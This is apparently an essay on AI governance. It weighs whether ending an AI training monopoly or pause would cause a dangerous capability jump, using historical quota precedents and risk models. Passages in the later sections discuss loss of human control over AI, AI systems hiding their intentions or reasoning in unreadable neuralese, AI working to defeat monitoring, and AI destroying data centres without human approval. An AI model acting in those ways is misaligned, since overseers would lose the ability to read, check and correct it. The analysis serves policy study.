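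They could do so because China had accepted a special safeguard when it joined the World Trade Organization. Until the end of 2008, an importing country could cap a Chinese textile product at 6% or 7.5% above the previous twelve months' imports by asking for consultations. The European Union agreed new temporary limits with China in the summer of 2005, China Daily (2005) reported. The United States followed with an agreement covering 34 products from January 2006 to December 2008, compared with the 19 products then under safeguards, according to *Benefits from Establishing Quotas on Certain Chinese Apparel Exports* (2005), a policy brief from the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

 

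USTR presents the new limits as tighter for core clothing than the safeguards would have been, but they came too late to undo the jump in exports. The 2006 quota for cotton knitted shirts was 1% above China's 2005 exports and more than eight times the 2004 quota.

There is no free-market trend from before the quotas to compare this with, so nobody can be sure whether Chinese exporters overshot, but it looks more like a delayed adjustment. The unit prices of Chinese goods whose quotas had been fully used fell 41% in 2005, partly because exporters shifted to cheaper varieties. The response was also predictable from an earlier round. Exports of products with fully used quotas rose 322% when the United States freed a batch in 2002, and 330% when it freed the last batch.

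The world market hardly surged. Global clothing exports grew 6.4% in 2005, while China's grew 19.9% and India's 25%, according to the Congressional Research Service. On these figures, China's share of clothing exports rose from about 24% to 27%, well short of the half of the world market that some observers had expected it to capture. Brambilla and colleagues found that nearly every other country's exports to the United States fell. Much of the surge therefore came from buyers moving their orders to the suppliers that quotas had restricted most.

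### Milk quotas

The European Union limited milk production from 1984 and ended its quotas on 31 March 2015. It confirmed the end date in 2008 and, to create what it called a "soft landing", raised the quotas 2% that year and 1% in each of the next five years. By the final year, only about a dozen of the 28 member states were still producing more than their quota, and the quotas no longer constrained production in the others.

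Milk deliveries across the European Union rose by only 2% to 3% in 2015, the year its milk quotas ended. They had grown faster in 2014, when the quotas were still in force but prices were high. Ireland was an exception because its quota had still been holding production down and its farmers had enlarged their herds, expecting it to end. Irish deliveries rose about 13% in 2015 and by 2020 were more than 40% above their 2014 level.

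Milk prices in the European Union fell by about a third between early 2014 and mid-2016, and the EU eventually paid farmers to produce less. Russia had banned European dairy products in August 2014 and Chinese demand had weakened, so the end of milk quotas was not the main cause.

In the terms used for AI, the Union raised what producers had (L) towards what they could produce (P) before it removed the limit, which left little overhang in most countries. Governments could try raising the ceiling on AI training in stages too, but they would find it harder to choose the increments, because a farmer's capacity grows by a few per cent a year, while the stock of AI chips has been doubling or tripling each year.

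### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, is the closest precedent for the end of an international monopoly. It began in 1964 and came to carry most international satellite traffic. Its treaty allowed rival international systems, but members had to consult Intelsat before using one, to make sure it would not do Intelsat significant economic harm.

The United States undermined this arrangement from within. In 1984 President Reagan declared that competing systems were in the national interest, and American regulators began to license them the following year. At first the regulators kept these systems out of the public telephone network, where Intelsat did most of its business, but they relaxed that restriction in stages during the 1990s.

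Rivals did not need to invent anything, because the manufacturers that built satellites for Intelsat also built them for national systems and could sell to anyone with a licence and enough money. Even so, the first private competitor, PanAmSat, did not launch a satellite until 1988. It launched its second only in 1994, the year another American company, Orion, launched its first. Building a satellite took years, and PanAmSat had to win permission to operate one country at a time. PanAmSat's first satellite was also much smaller than the ones Intelsat was about to launch, so the early entrants were still catching up with Intelsat. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat five years later.

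Companies that worked for an exclusive AI body could likewise sell their skills elsewhere once its monopoly ended. But PanAmSat had to buy and launch satellites, whereas many outsiders in AI would already have the chips they needed. Intelsat's slow decline is therefore better evidence about newcomers than about former frontier companies.

### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for safety reasons. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

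These pauses are too short to show whether an overhang forms. At the five-year example's rate of 0.88 OOM a year, two weeks would add about 8% to outsiders' potential and six weeks about 26%. Either increase would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models. The companies also continued other work, and their competitors did not have to pause. A wider pause in training that OpenAI announced in late September is too recent to have produced any evidence.

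### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Output jumped where producers had capacity ready and the limit was still restricting them, as with Soviet bombs, Chinese clothing and Irish milk. It rose much less where governments had already loosened the limit, and slowly where newcomers had to build their equipment first. These cases are not a random sample, since people write more about restrictions that caused trouble when they ended. But they make a surge after an AI monopoly more likely than Heninger's search suggests, because outsiders would probably own many usable chips. They also suggest that a few well-prepared actors would account for most of the surge.

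None of these jumps was as large as the one in the five-year AI example. Chinese exports of cotton knitted shirts in 2005 were 0.9 OOM above the previous year's quota, and the yield of Soviet tests in 1961 was 0.7 OOM above that of 1958. The overhang in the example is 3.2 OOM. The comparison exaggerates the difference because capability rises much more slowly than effective compute, but these cases still don't directly support a jump of that size.

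The clothing and milk cases differ from AI in a more basic way, because Chinese factories and Irish farmers were producing more of what they already knew how to produce, while outsiders in AI would be trying to build something they had never built. The Soviet tests are a better comparison because designers did try new devices, but they had been testing thermonuclear weapons for years before the moratorium.

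Markets also restrained the growth in clothing and milk. Each additional shirt or litre was harder to sell than the last, and importing countries could block imports again. An AI surge could instead accelerate itself if AI took over AI research, but we can't tell from these cases how likely that is.

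## Would a sudden jump be more dangerous than steady progress?

Unlike a surge in shirts or milk, which mostly hurts rival producers, a surge in AI capability could be dangerous in itself, because developers would have to find and fix faults in new systems while those systems were rapidly getting stronger. People disagree about whether it would be more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, and much of the disagreement is about how risk changes with the speed of progress.

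### Less time to find mistakes

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, gives the standard argument that a sudden jump would be more dangerous. Developers make AI safe by observing how a system behaves and correcting it, and they rarely get anything complex right on the first try. If progress is gradual, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and tested systems from the previous generation can help check the new one. If capability jumps, developers have less time to test and correct the new system, which may be smarter than its makers and all their trusted systems combined.

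Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, comes from such jumps. She expects progress to be gradual if governments don't intervene, because larger training runs bring diminishing returns. On this view, a pause would create a danger that is mostly absent today.

Her estimate of the hardware gain is modest. She assumes that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which gives a 16-fold gain over ten years. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 49% a year, the gain would be about 54-fold. She accepts that lifting a pause gradually would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause. She also doubts that governments would keep to a carefully planned schedule.

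A jump could also concentrate power. Followers now trail the leaders by roughly half a year. In the five-year example, the first outsider to finish a large training run would be about three years of ordinary progress ahead of outsiders still preparing theirs. The lead would last only until they finished, but a few months might be enough if AI took over AI research in the meantime. An exclusive body reduces this danger because an outsider must surpass the body's own systems before it leads the world, but this offers little protection if the body has moved slowly.

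Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. This applies to catch-up as well as overshoot. MAGIC might have studied its systems for years in a sealed facility, but banks, schools and police forces would first encounter such systems after the monopoly ended. If an exclusive body licensed its models instead, people would have much less to adapt to at once.

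Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In his abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends in many cases moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk. Somebody who cares mainly about future generations would have much less reason to accept a dangerous jump to save a few years.

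### A ban that governments are afraid to lift

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued algorithmic innovations) raised a different problem in the same 2023 debate: society might restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. He put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%.

One of Barnett's reasons is the overhang itself. The longer a restriction lasts, the larger the jump that would follow it. Governments that foresee this may extend the restriction or lift it very slowly, while the potential jump keeps growing. Demanding proof of safety would also prolong the restriction, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Barnett's precedent is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

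A monopoly might be even harder to end than a pause, because the exclusive body's member states could cite the danger of a jump as a respectable reason to keep a valuable technology to themselves. They might even be right, especially if the body had moved slowly and most of the jump would be overshoot.

If the monopoly became permanent, AI would still advance, so less of its benefit would be lost than under a permanent pause. But one organisation would control the most powerful technology in the world, and keeping others out would become steadily harder. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10^24 FLOP of compute, MAGIC's ceiling, cost around $1 million. He thought a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A government afraid to open the field may therefore lose control of when it opens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that growing compute can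 undermine an agreement while both sides are still complying.

### Would the delay make AI safer?

Supporters of a pause reply that a restriction that ends in a jump was badly designed. One critic of Belrose agreed that stopping for a while and then removing every limit would make a sudden takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only with a global consensus on safety.

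This is a fair defence of the best proposals, but Belrose objects to the restrictions that governments are likely to adopt. She expects those to leave out hardware because chips have so many other uses. Even MAGIC is incomplete by the commenter's standard, since it would control the chip supply but includes no plan for an opening.

The other reply is that researchers could use the delay to make AI safer. Belrose doubts they would make much progress, because during a pause they could test their ideas only on existing models. She blames the lack of realistic systems for the poor results of safety research before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. This objection largely doesn't apply to a monopoly, because the exclusive body's researchers would be working on the most capable systems in the world.

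The results would still have to reach the outsiders, because they would be making the jump. Belrose argues that safety and capabilities research are almost inseparable. If she is right, publishing the exclusive body's safety methods when the monopoly ends would also make the outsiders' systems more powerful, but keeping the methods secret would leave the outsiders to repeat the body's mistakes.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

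*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how a delay affects risk. The model follows a developer from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

Catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, can come from two sources:

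- **State hazard** is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability in use. It adds up with time.
- **Step hazard** is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It adds up with each unit of capability gained.

The distinction is Bostrom's, from his 2014 book, as Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, notes. Gan adds safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger:

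danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × protection factor

The protection factor starts at 1 and falls as researchers learn. A month of safety research at the usual level of spending reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. A developer that goes more slowly spends more months at each level, so it faces more state hazard. It still takes the same steps, so its total step hazard doesn't change. Going slowly therefore increases the total danger. In this model, going slowly helps only by giving safety research more time to make progress.

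Now add growing compute. The developer's total doubles every six months, whether or not it is developing anything, and at full speed it spends half of that total on capability research. If it waits for a year, the total quadruples. To carry on exactly as it would have done a year earlier, it then needs only a quarter of its old share:

1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8

One eighth of the larger computing total equals half of the original total. In what Gan calls a replay, the developer uses that eighth to pass every milestone at the original speed, exactly a year late, and can use the other three eighths for safety research or customers.

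An overhang therefore allows a jump but doesn't require one. The developer could also go back to spending half of its compute on capability research. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the research would start out twice as fast as before and finish in about 11 months instead of 18.

The choice becomes starker after a longer wait. In the five-year example, outsiders' largest possible training run grew 100-fold. If their total compute had also grown 100-fold, then under Gan's equations they could repeat the old path with 0.5% of it. Using half would take about three months.

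### When a pause helps and when it harms

These are some of Gan's results for a developer that takes about a year's delay, or none:

| Safety research | What the developer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Works as assumed | Goes at full speed throughout | 75% |
| Works as assumed | Pauses for a year with extra safety research, then resumes with half its compute | 20% |
| Works as assumed | Pauses in the same way, then replays the old path | 15% |
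| Works as assumed | Puts everything into safety for a year, then all spare compute during the replay | 2% |
| Achieves nothing | Pauses for a year at the start, then resumes with half its compute | 70% |
| Achieves nothing | Never pauses, but cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute | 80% |

If safety research works, most of the benefit comes from the year of learning. Resuming with half of the enlarged compute is only about five percentage points worse than a replay, and part of that gap is because the faster developer pauses six weeks later. Under the safest option, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

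If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at the start still reduces the risk slightly, from 75% to 70%, because the developer waits while its system is fairly harmless and then uses its extra compute to get through the dangerous levels faster. A year's pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because by then the system in use is already dangerous. An exclusive body that stopped development while running a very capable system could face the same problem, since halting would protect the world only from the next system and not from the one already in use.

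The best time to pause also depends on how well early lessons carry over to later systems. If they carry over fully, the best time is at the beginning. If half of the knowledge becomes useless and the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, the best time is after about nine months. This later pause is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly first and pause later, and to Forethought's hope that a monopolist could slow down once it had many AI systems to help with safety research.

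The overlap between safety and capability research that Belrose points out matters less here than one might expect. If a fifth of the compute spent on safety also advances capability, the year's pause with extra safety research lowers the risk in the model by 49 points instead of 55. This overlap might matter more after a monopoly, since competitors would get the published methods.

Gan warns that the numbers are judgements rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure for the productivity of safety research is based on the same group's estimate that regulation based on outside risk assessments would cut the probability to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Other forecasters put the overall risk much lower, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

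The model also describes a single developer that does the safety research and then uses it. After a monopoly ended, the outsiders making the jump would not be the organisation that had done the research. If they received none of its results, their situation would be closer to the rows in which safety research achieves nothing, although they could learn something from their own weaker models.

### Does danger grow faster than speed?

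Gan assumes that a developer moving twice as fast runs twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so speed doesn't change the total hazard. A small calculation can show that the warning about overhang depends on whether this assumption is right.

Let v be the speed of progress, and suppose that the danger per month is c × v^p, where c is a constant and p describes how strongly danger responds to speed. Covering a distance D in capability takes D / v months. So:

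total danger = c × v^p × D / v = c × D × v^(p − 1)

Suppose that covering the distance at the old speed carries a total danger of 0.1, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. At four times the speed:

| p | Total danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a quarter as much | 2.5% |
| 1 | the same | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | twice as much | 18% |
| 2 | four times as much | 33% |

State hazard is the case p = 0, where moving faster is safer because it shortens exposure. Step hazard is the case p = 1. Gan's model includes only these two hazards, so moving faster can do harm in the model only by leaving less time for safety research. Belrose's view implies that p is greater than 1.

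Gan takes this point from a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which separates risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress. If danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, the fast catch-up after a pause could add risk. An earlier model by Aschenbrenner gives a reason to favour speed. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises it, faster growth raises the danger each year, but society may face fewer dangerous years because it sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety. That argument applies to an AI surge only if the extra resources go into safety, which is doubtful when many developers have just started competing.

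Nobody has measured p, but it might be about 2. Suppose that testing a system properly takes six months, and that the danger of each new step is proportional to how far it goes beyond the last tested system. A developer that doubles its speed gets twice as far ahead of the tests, so each step is twice as dangerous, and it takes twice as many steps a month. The monthly danger is therefore four times as high, which means it rises with the square of the developer's speed (p = 2).

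If testing speeds up along with development, perhaps because AI systems do most of the testing, the developer doesn't get further ahead of the tests and p goes back to 1. Some testing could speed up this way, but some faults appear only after many people have used a system for months. Laws and institutions also will not adapt four times as fast just because developers have more chips.

On this reasoning, an exclusive body makes a jump less dangerous up to the level it has reached, which no pause could do, because the tests already exist and outsiders can advance quickly without getting ahead of them. Beyond that level, the faster outsiders advance, the further they get ahead of testing. The benefit also depends on outsiders having the body's test results and building systems similar enough for those results to apply.

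### Twenty projects instead of one

A monopoly has one organisation taking risks at the frontier. Suppose that twenty independent projects replace it, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

With five projects, which is closer to the handful that might finish a system in the first year, it is about 10%.

The calculation depends heavily on the projects being independent. If they all used the same published method and the danger lay in a hidden flaw in that method, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, either all twenty fail or none does, and the chance of any failure is 2%, the same as for a single project. Real projects would fall between these extremes, since they would share many methods but differ in how carefully they tested their systems and how well they guarded them. Projects could also learn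 from one another's minor accidents, and the first safe systems might help contain later failures elsewhere.

There are also reasons to expect a worse result. The 2% is an invented figure, and an opening would probably raise it for many projects, because a newcomer has less experience than the exclusive body and more reason to hurry. Binder found that even selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. A project can use a better technique to go faster rather than to become safer.

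### Competition and the choice to go slowly

While the monopoly lasts, the exclusive body can choose to follow the old path again, because nobody is allowed to overtake it. Once the monopoly ends, an outsider that spent one eighth of its compute on capability research would take 18 months to make the progress that rivals could make in 11.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies this situation with three laboratories. Each gains by finishing sooner, partly because it is more likely to win the market. But a catastrophe at any of them would destroy all three, so each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Left to themselves, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

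Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The finding is how much more slowly the same laboratories would want to go if none of them could be overtaken. Removing the race for the market, while each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others, would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That figure falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If the risk is below about 12%, as the surveys of AI researchers suggest, no strength of competition would make the laboratories choose the assumed speed, so these results don't extend to the case where AI is fairly safe.

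Adding laboratories raises the total risk in Gan's calibrated cases, even when each one slows down a little in response. One laboratory's restraint also does little to lower it, because the others only partly match that restraint.

Gan finds one situation in which laboratories slow down without a rule requiring it. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings on capability, none could get ahead and there would be nothing to race for. An exclusive body that published its methods when its monopoly ended would move outsiders partway there, but only for as long as they kept publishing their own discoveries. They would also still have different numbers of chips.

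Safety requirements alone would not remove the pressure to move quickly. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its compute for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, still far above the 4% under a common rule on speed.

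## Which inputs should be held back during the exclusive phase?

A common rule on speed has to restrict something developers need, and the main candidates are chips and methods. Whatever the rule leaves free will keep accumulating, so the choice also affects what outsiders will have when the monopoly ends. One recent plan would restrict new methods and let the supply of chips grow. One of its critics would restrict chips and let methods improve slowly, and a draft treaty from 2025 would restrict both. All three propose agreements between governments rather than monopolies, so only some of the arguments for and against them apply to an exclusive body.

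### Plan A: more chips, few new methods

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes what they would like governments to do. In the scenario, developers would create superintelligence in 2030 if there were no deal. The United States and China agree to delay it until 2040, mainly by preventing an intelligence explosion.

Under Plan A, each government licenses and regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing, so the plan isn't a monopoly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it is also meant to spread power across more companies and countries. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argues that a monopoly on AI would be terrible. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*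 (2026), a follow-up post about further research, lists an international project with everyone else kept well behind as a separate option, and says nobody has worked it out in nearly as much detail as Plan A.

Plan A has two kinds of data centre. Developers may train new models only in research centres, where they must publish what they do and inspectors from several countries watch them. The centres that serve customers stay private, but Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that slow connections between chips would make these centres very inefficient for training. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99% of the relevant compute is in sites large enough for governments to declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

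A consortium of participating governments decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. Meanwhile, it lets companies train larger models, so most of the improvement in AI comes from more chips.

The main reason for this choice is that a hidden project can copy methods, which are information, but has to obtain chips physically. In the comments on the follow-up post, someone writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project says that the plan deliberately expands compute for this reason. Another commenter quotes the plan's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal. If the legal stock then grew 100-fold and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to between 0.001% and 0.014%. The hidden project would be as strong as before, but legal developers would be much further ahead of it.

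Extra chips may also make AI easier to supervise. Today's reasoning models write out their steps in words, which people can read. To get more from a smaller system, a developer short of chips might turn to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in streams of numbers that people can't read. With plenty of chips, the developer could instead build a larger model that still reasons in words. The chips could also run AI systems that do safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could make superintelligence safe within a decade, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

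Publishing everything should also discourage companies from looking for new methods, since they could no longer profit from keeping them secret. But governments would have to keep deciding which methods are acceptable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute but barely explains how they would decide what to allow. This gap is serious because a small change to a training recipe may improve both a model's behavior and its general ability, and regulators would have to judge the change before anyone had tried it at scale.

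### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson's main objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) is that the plan would build up a stock of new chips, and companies and governments could suddenly turn all of them to automated AI research if the deal broke down.

He quotes the plan's supplement, which has the world's compute growing by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. His calculation uses the middle of the later range:

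2030 to 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 OOM, or about 100 times

2033 to 2040: 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 OOM, or about 100 times again

He then takes an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion five times faster:

breakdown in 2033: 5^2 = 25 times faster

breakdown in 2040: 5^4 = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600

An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

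The factor of five is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post gives a best guess that ten times *less* compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo put the effect of a tenfold change at roughly three times in either direction. That is close to Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives 3.2. The next table applies each factor to an explosion that would have taken a year:

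| Speed-up from 10× compute | Length after 100× growth | Length after 10,000× growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

With a factor of five, the plan's range for growth after 2034 gives a speed-up in 2040 of about 240 to 1,600 times.

The right-hand column is hard to believe, because some steps in research need calendar time however many chips there are. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an experiment turned out, more computing power won't give them the result on the first day. Suppose that a tenth of the original year, or about five weeks, consists of such waiting, and the rest speeds up as Davidson calculates:

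2033: 0.1 + 0.9 / 25 = 0.136 years, or about 50 days

2040: 0.1 + 0.9 / 625 = 0.101 years, or about 37 days

The speed-up would then be about 7 times in 2033 and could never exceed 10 times. AI researchers might find ways to avoid much of the waiting, but they would need time to test them. There is also reason to expect that adding chips would have a smaller effect than removing them, because a developer that loses most of its chips is limited mainly by chips, while one with 10,000 times as many will run into other shortages.

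So Davidson is probably right about the direction and wrong about the size, at least for 2040. Even so, if a government took a month to agree on a response, much of a 50-day explosion would already be over.

Chips are only part of the problem, because under Plan A, methods that everybody knew but nobody was allowed to use would also accumulate. Anyone who broke the deal could start using them almost immediately. Under a training ceiling, outsiders would already be using most ordinary improvements when the exclusive phase ended, but a ban on using them would delay them all until the jump.

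The chips have a less direct effect. Plan A lets companies use their growing stock of chips to train larger models, so the AI systems it permits improve along with the hardware. The banned methods would cause most of the immediate jump, and the chips would determine how fast AI research progressed afterwards.

Davidson also expects more and more companies and countries to acquire the chips and methods they need for their own explosion during the 2030s. Each would have a reason to cheat, because a secret explosion might give it superintelligence within a week, and each would be tempted to go first if it feared that another would cheat.

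How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

### Destroying the new data centres

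Plan A has a safeguard against this, called mutually assured compute destruction. If one side breaks the deal, the other destroys the data centres that the violator has built since the deal began. Both would then be left with roughly the chips they held at the start. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), similarly relies on states sabotaging any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI.

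The United States and China would each have access to kill switches in the new data centres. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. As a cruder backup, each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. If an intelligence explosion can finish in days, an investigation lasting several days may end too late. The violator might also copy its best model elsewhere before losing its chips, then rebuild with a head start. Monitoring would be particularly hard to trust if the violator had millions of expert-level AI systems working to defeat it. He therefore suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help anyone evade monitoring.

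The destruction would have to be just as fast, and a violator could prepare to defend its data centres. Enforcement would be harder with more countries. Suppose Europe reached the frontier and placed some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European violation, and could not stop Europe and China if they cheated together.

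Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would punish a violation, because the fear of retaliation that keeps a country from launching a nuclear attack would also keep it from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China could avoid that loss by joining the race instead.

Destruction would also leave China in a worse position for the race. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country keeps a protected reserve that matches what it held before the deal, and the United States holds 80% of the total reserves and China 8%. If only those reserves survived, China's compute would fall from a little over half of the United States' to a tenth.

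Governments would have to destroy a violator's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise it could soon rebuild. By then, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against such destruction. He suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry it out without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy, and governments would have to trust AI with an irreversible decision before they knew how to make the most advanced AI safe.

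On Lawfare, Kokotajlo replied that the destruction is a fail-safe, and that the rest of Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. He argued that if the deal collapsed, perhaps in a conflict over Taiwan, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and kill switches would let them destroy the data centres with less danger of a world war. This is a good argument for installing the switches, but it doesn't remove Davidson's doubt, because in an ambiguous case a government might hesitate until the intelligence explosion was over. In a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project also concedes that a version of Plan A could meet his concern by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says this version would be "more enforceable".

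The safeguard is also limited for an exclusive body because it is a response to cheating, whereas a planned opening would make frontier training legal for everyone. Nobody would have grounds to destroy data centres whose owners were obeying the rules, so any accumulated chips would remain.

### Limiting chips and letting methods improve

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better methods. If the agreement failed, far fewer spare chips would be available to speed up an intelligence explosion. A similar proposal would keep Plan A's monitoring but tightly restrict the supply of chips. Its supporters think this restriction alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

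That forecast depends on how much software progress needs compute. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), a complete freeze on compute would stop progress. But the model assumes that software can't drive an explosion by itself, and Plan A's supporters fear that it can.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a less extreme possibility. It uses a standard economic formula for how well one input can replace another. If a company has an unlimited supply of AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, the greatest speed its software progress can reach, compared with today's, is:

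maximum speed = a^(1/s)

Here a is the importance of compute in research, which the essay sets at one half, and s describes how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. The more negative s is, the worse they do this. Epoch AI's value of −0.4 gives a maximum of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's speed. Economists' estimates of s run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

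In this formula, the maximum is proportional to the number of chips, so 100 times more chips would raise it from 6 to 600, though diminishing returns might prevent a company from getting near that limit. A shortage of chips could therefore be the only thing preventing a very fast explosion, and Plan A's growing stock of chips would do the most harm in that case. If researchers can easily make up for missing chips, a limit on chips would offer much less protection.

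Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He prefers to begin by limiting chips, because governments should keep the choice open while they learn more. They may find out, for example, whether they can detect violations quickly or eliminate hidden projects. If they later decide that larger, more readable models would be safer, they can build more data centres. That would take time, but nobody would have to give anything up. If they begin by expanding compute and the safeguard doesn't work, they will have to destroy data centres and factories that are earning their owners enormous sums.

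This is a strong argument, but a freeze on all AI chips would hold back the many companies that have nothing to do with frontier training. It would also leave customers competing for a fixed supply and put governments under constant pressure to make exceptions. The longer the freeze lasted, the more chip designers and factory engineers would move to other work, making it harder to expand chip production again.

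Software progress also leaks, so a hidden project that can't copy a legal developer's data centre could still benefit from any new methods that got out. Davidson proposes better security, and suggests that legal developers concentrate on methods that work only at large scale, which would be little use to a small hidden project. Developers could also design their software and chips to fit each other so closely that the software ran badly on other chips. These measures would also help an exclusive body keep its lead, but the first two would leave outsiders more to gain when the monopoly ended, because they would then have the permission and the scale to use such methods.

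Other critics worry about unexpected inventions. In a comment on Davidson's Forethought post, one reader asks what would happen if someone invented a new kind of AI that learned from far less data and kept learning while in use. The reader thinks governments would struggle to agree on which research was acceptable, whereas today's AI is relatively easy to control because it needs so much compute. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) is that sudden inventions that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that nothing in the plan would make them more common. The historical evidence on software supports that reply, but one such invention would be enough to make a ten-year agreement fail.

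With a freeze on chips, regulators would not have to get every decision about research right. If they approved a dangerous method by mistake, developers would have only a limited number of chips to use it on. Under Plan A, developers could use the same method on a stock of chips that might be 100 or 10,000 times larger.

### Limiting both

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) proposes restricting both inputs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as MAGIC's, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

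At 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a single unmonitored cluster would have great difficulty exceeding it. But eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. A limit on compute wouldn't stop that research, so governments would also ban it. The ban would cover more efficient ways of training AI, training on scattered or ordinary computers, and the design of better AI chips.

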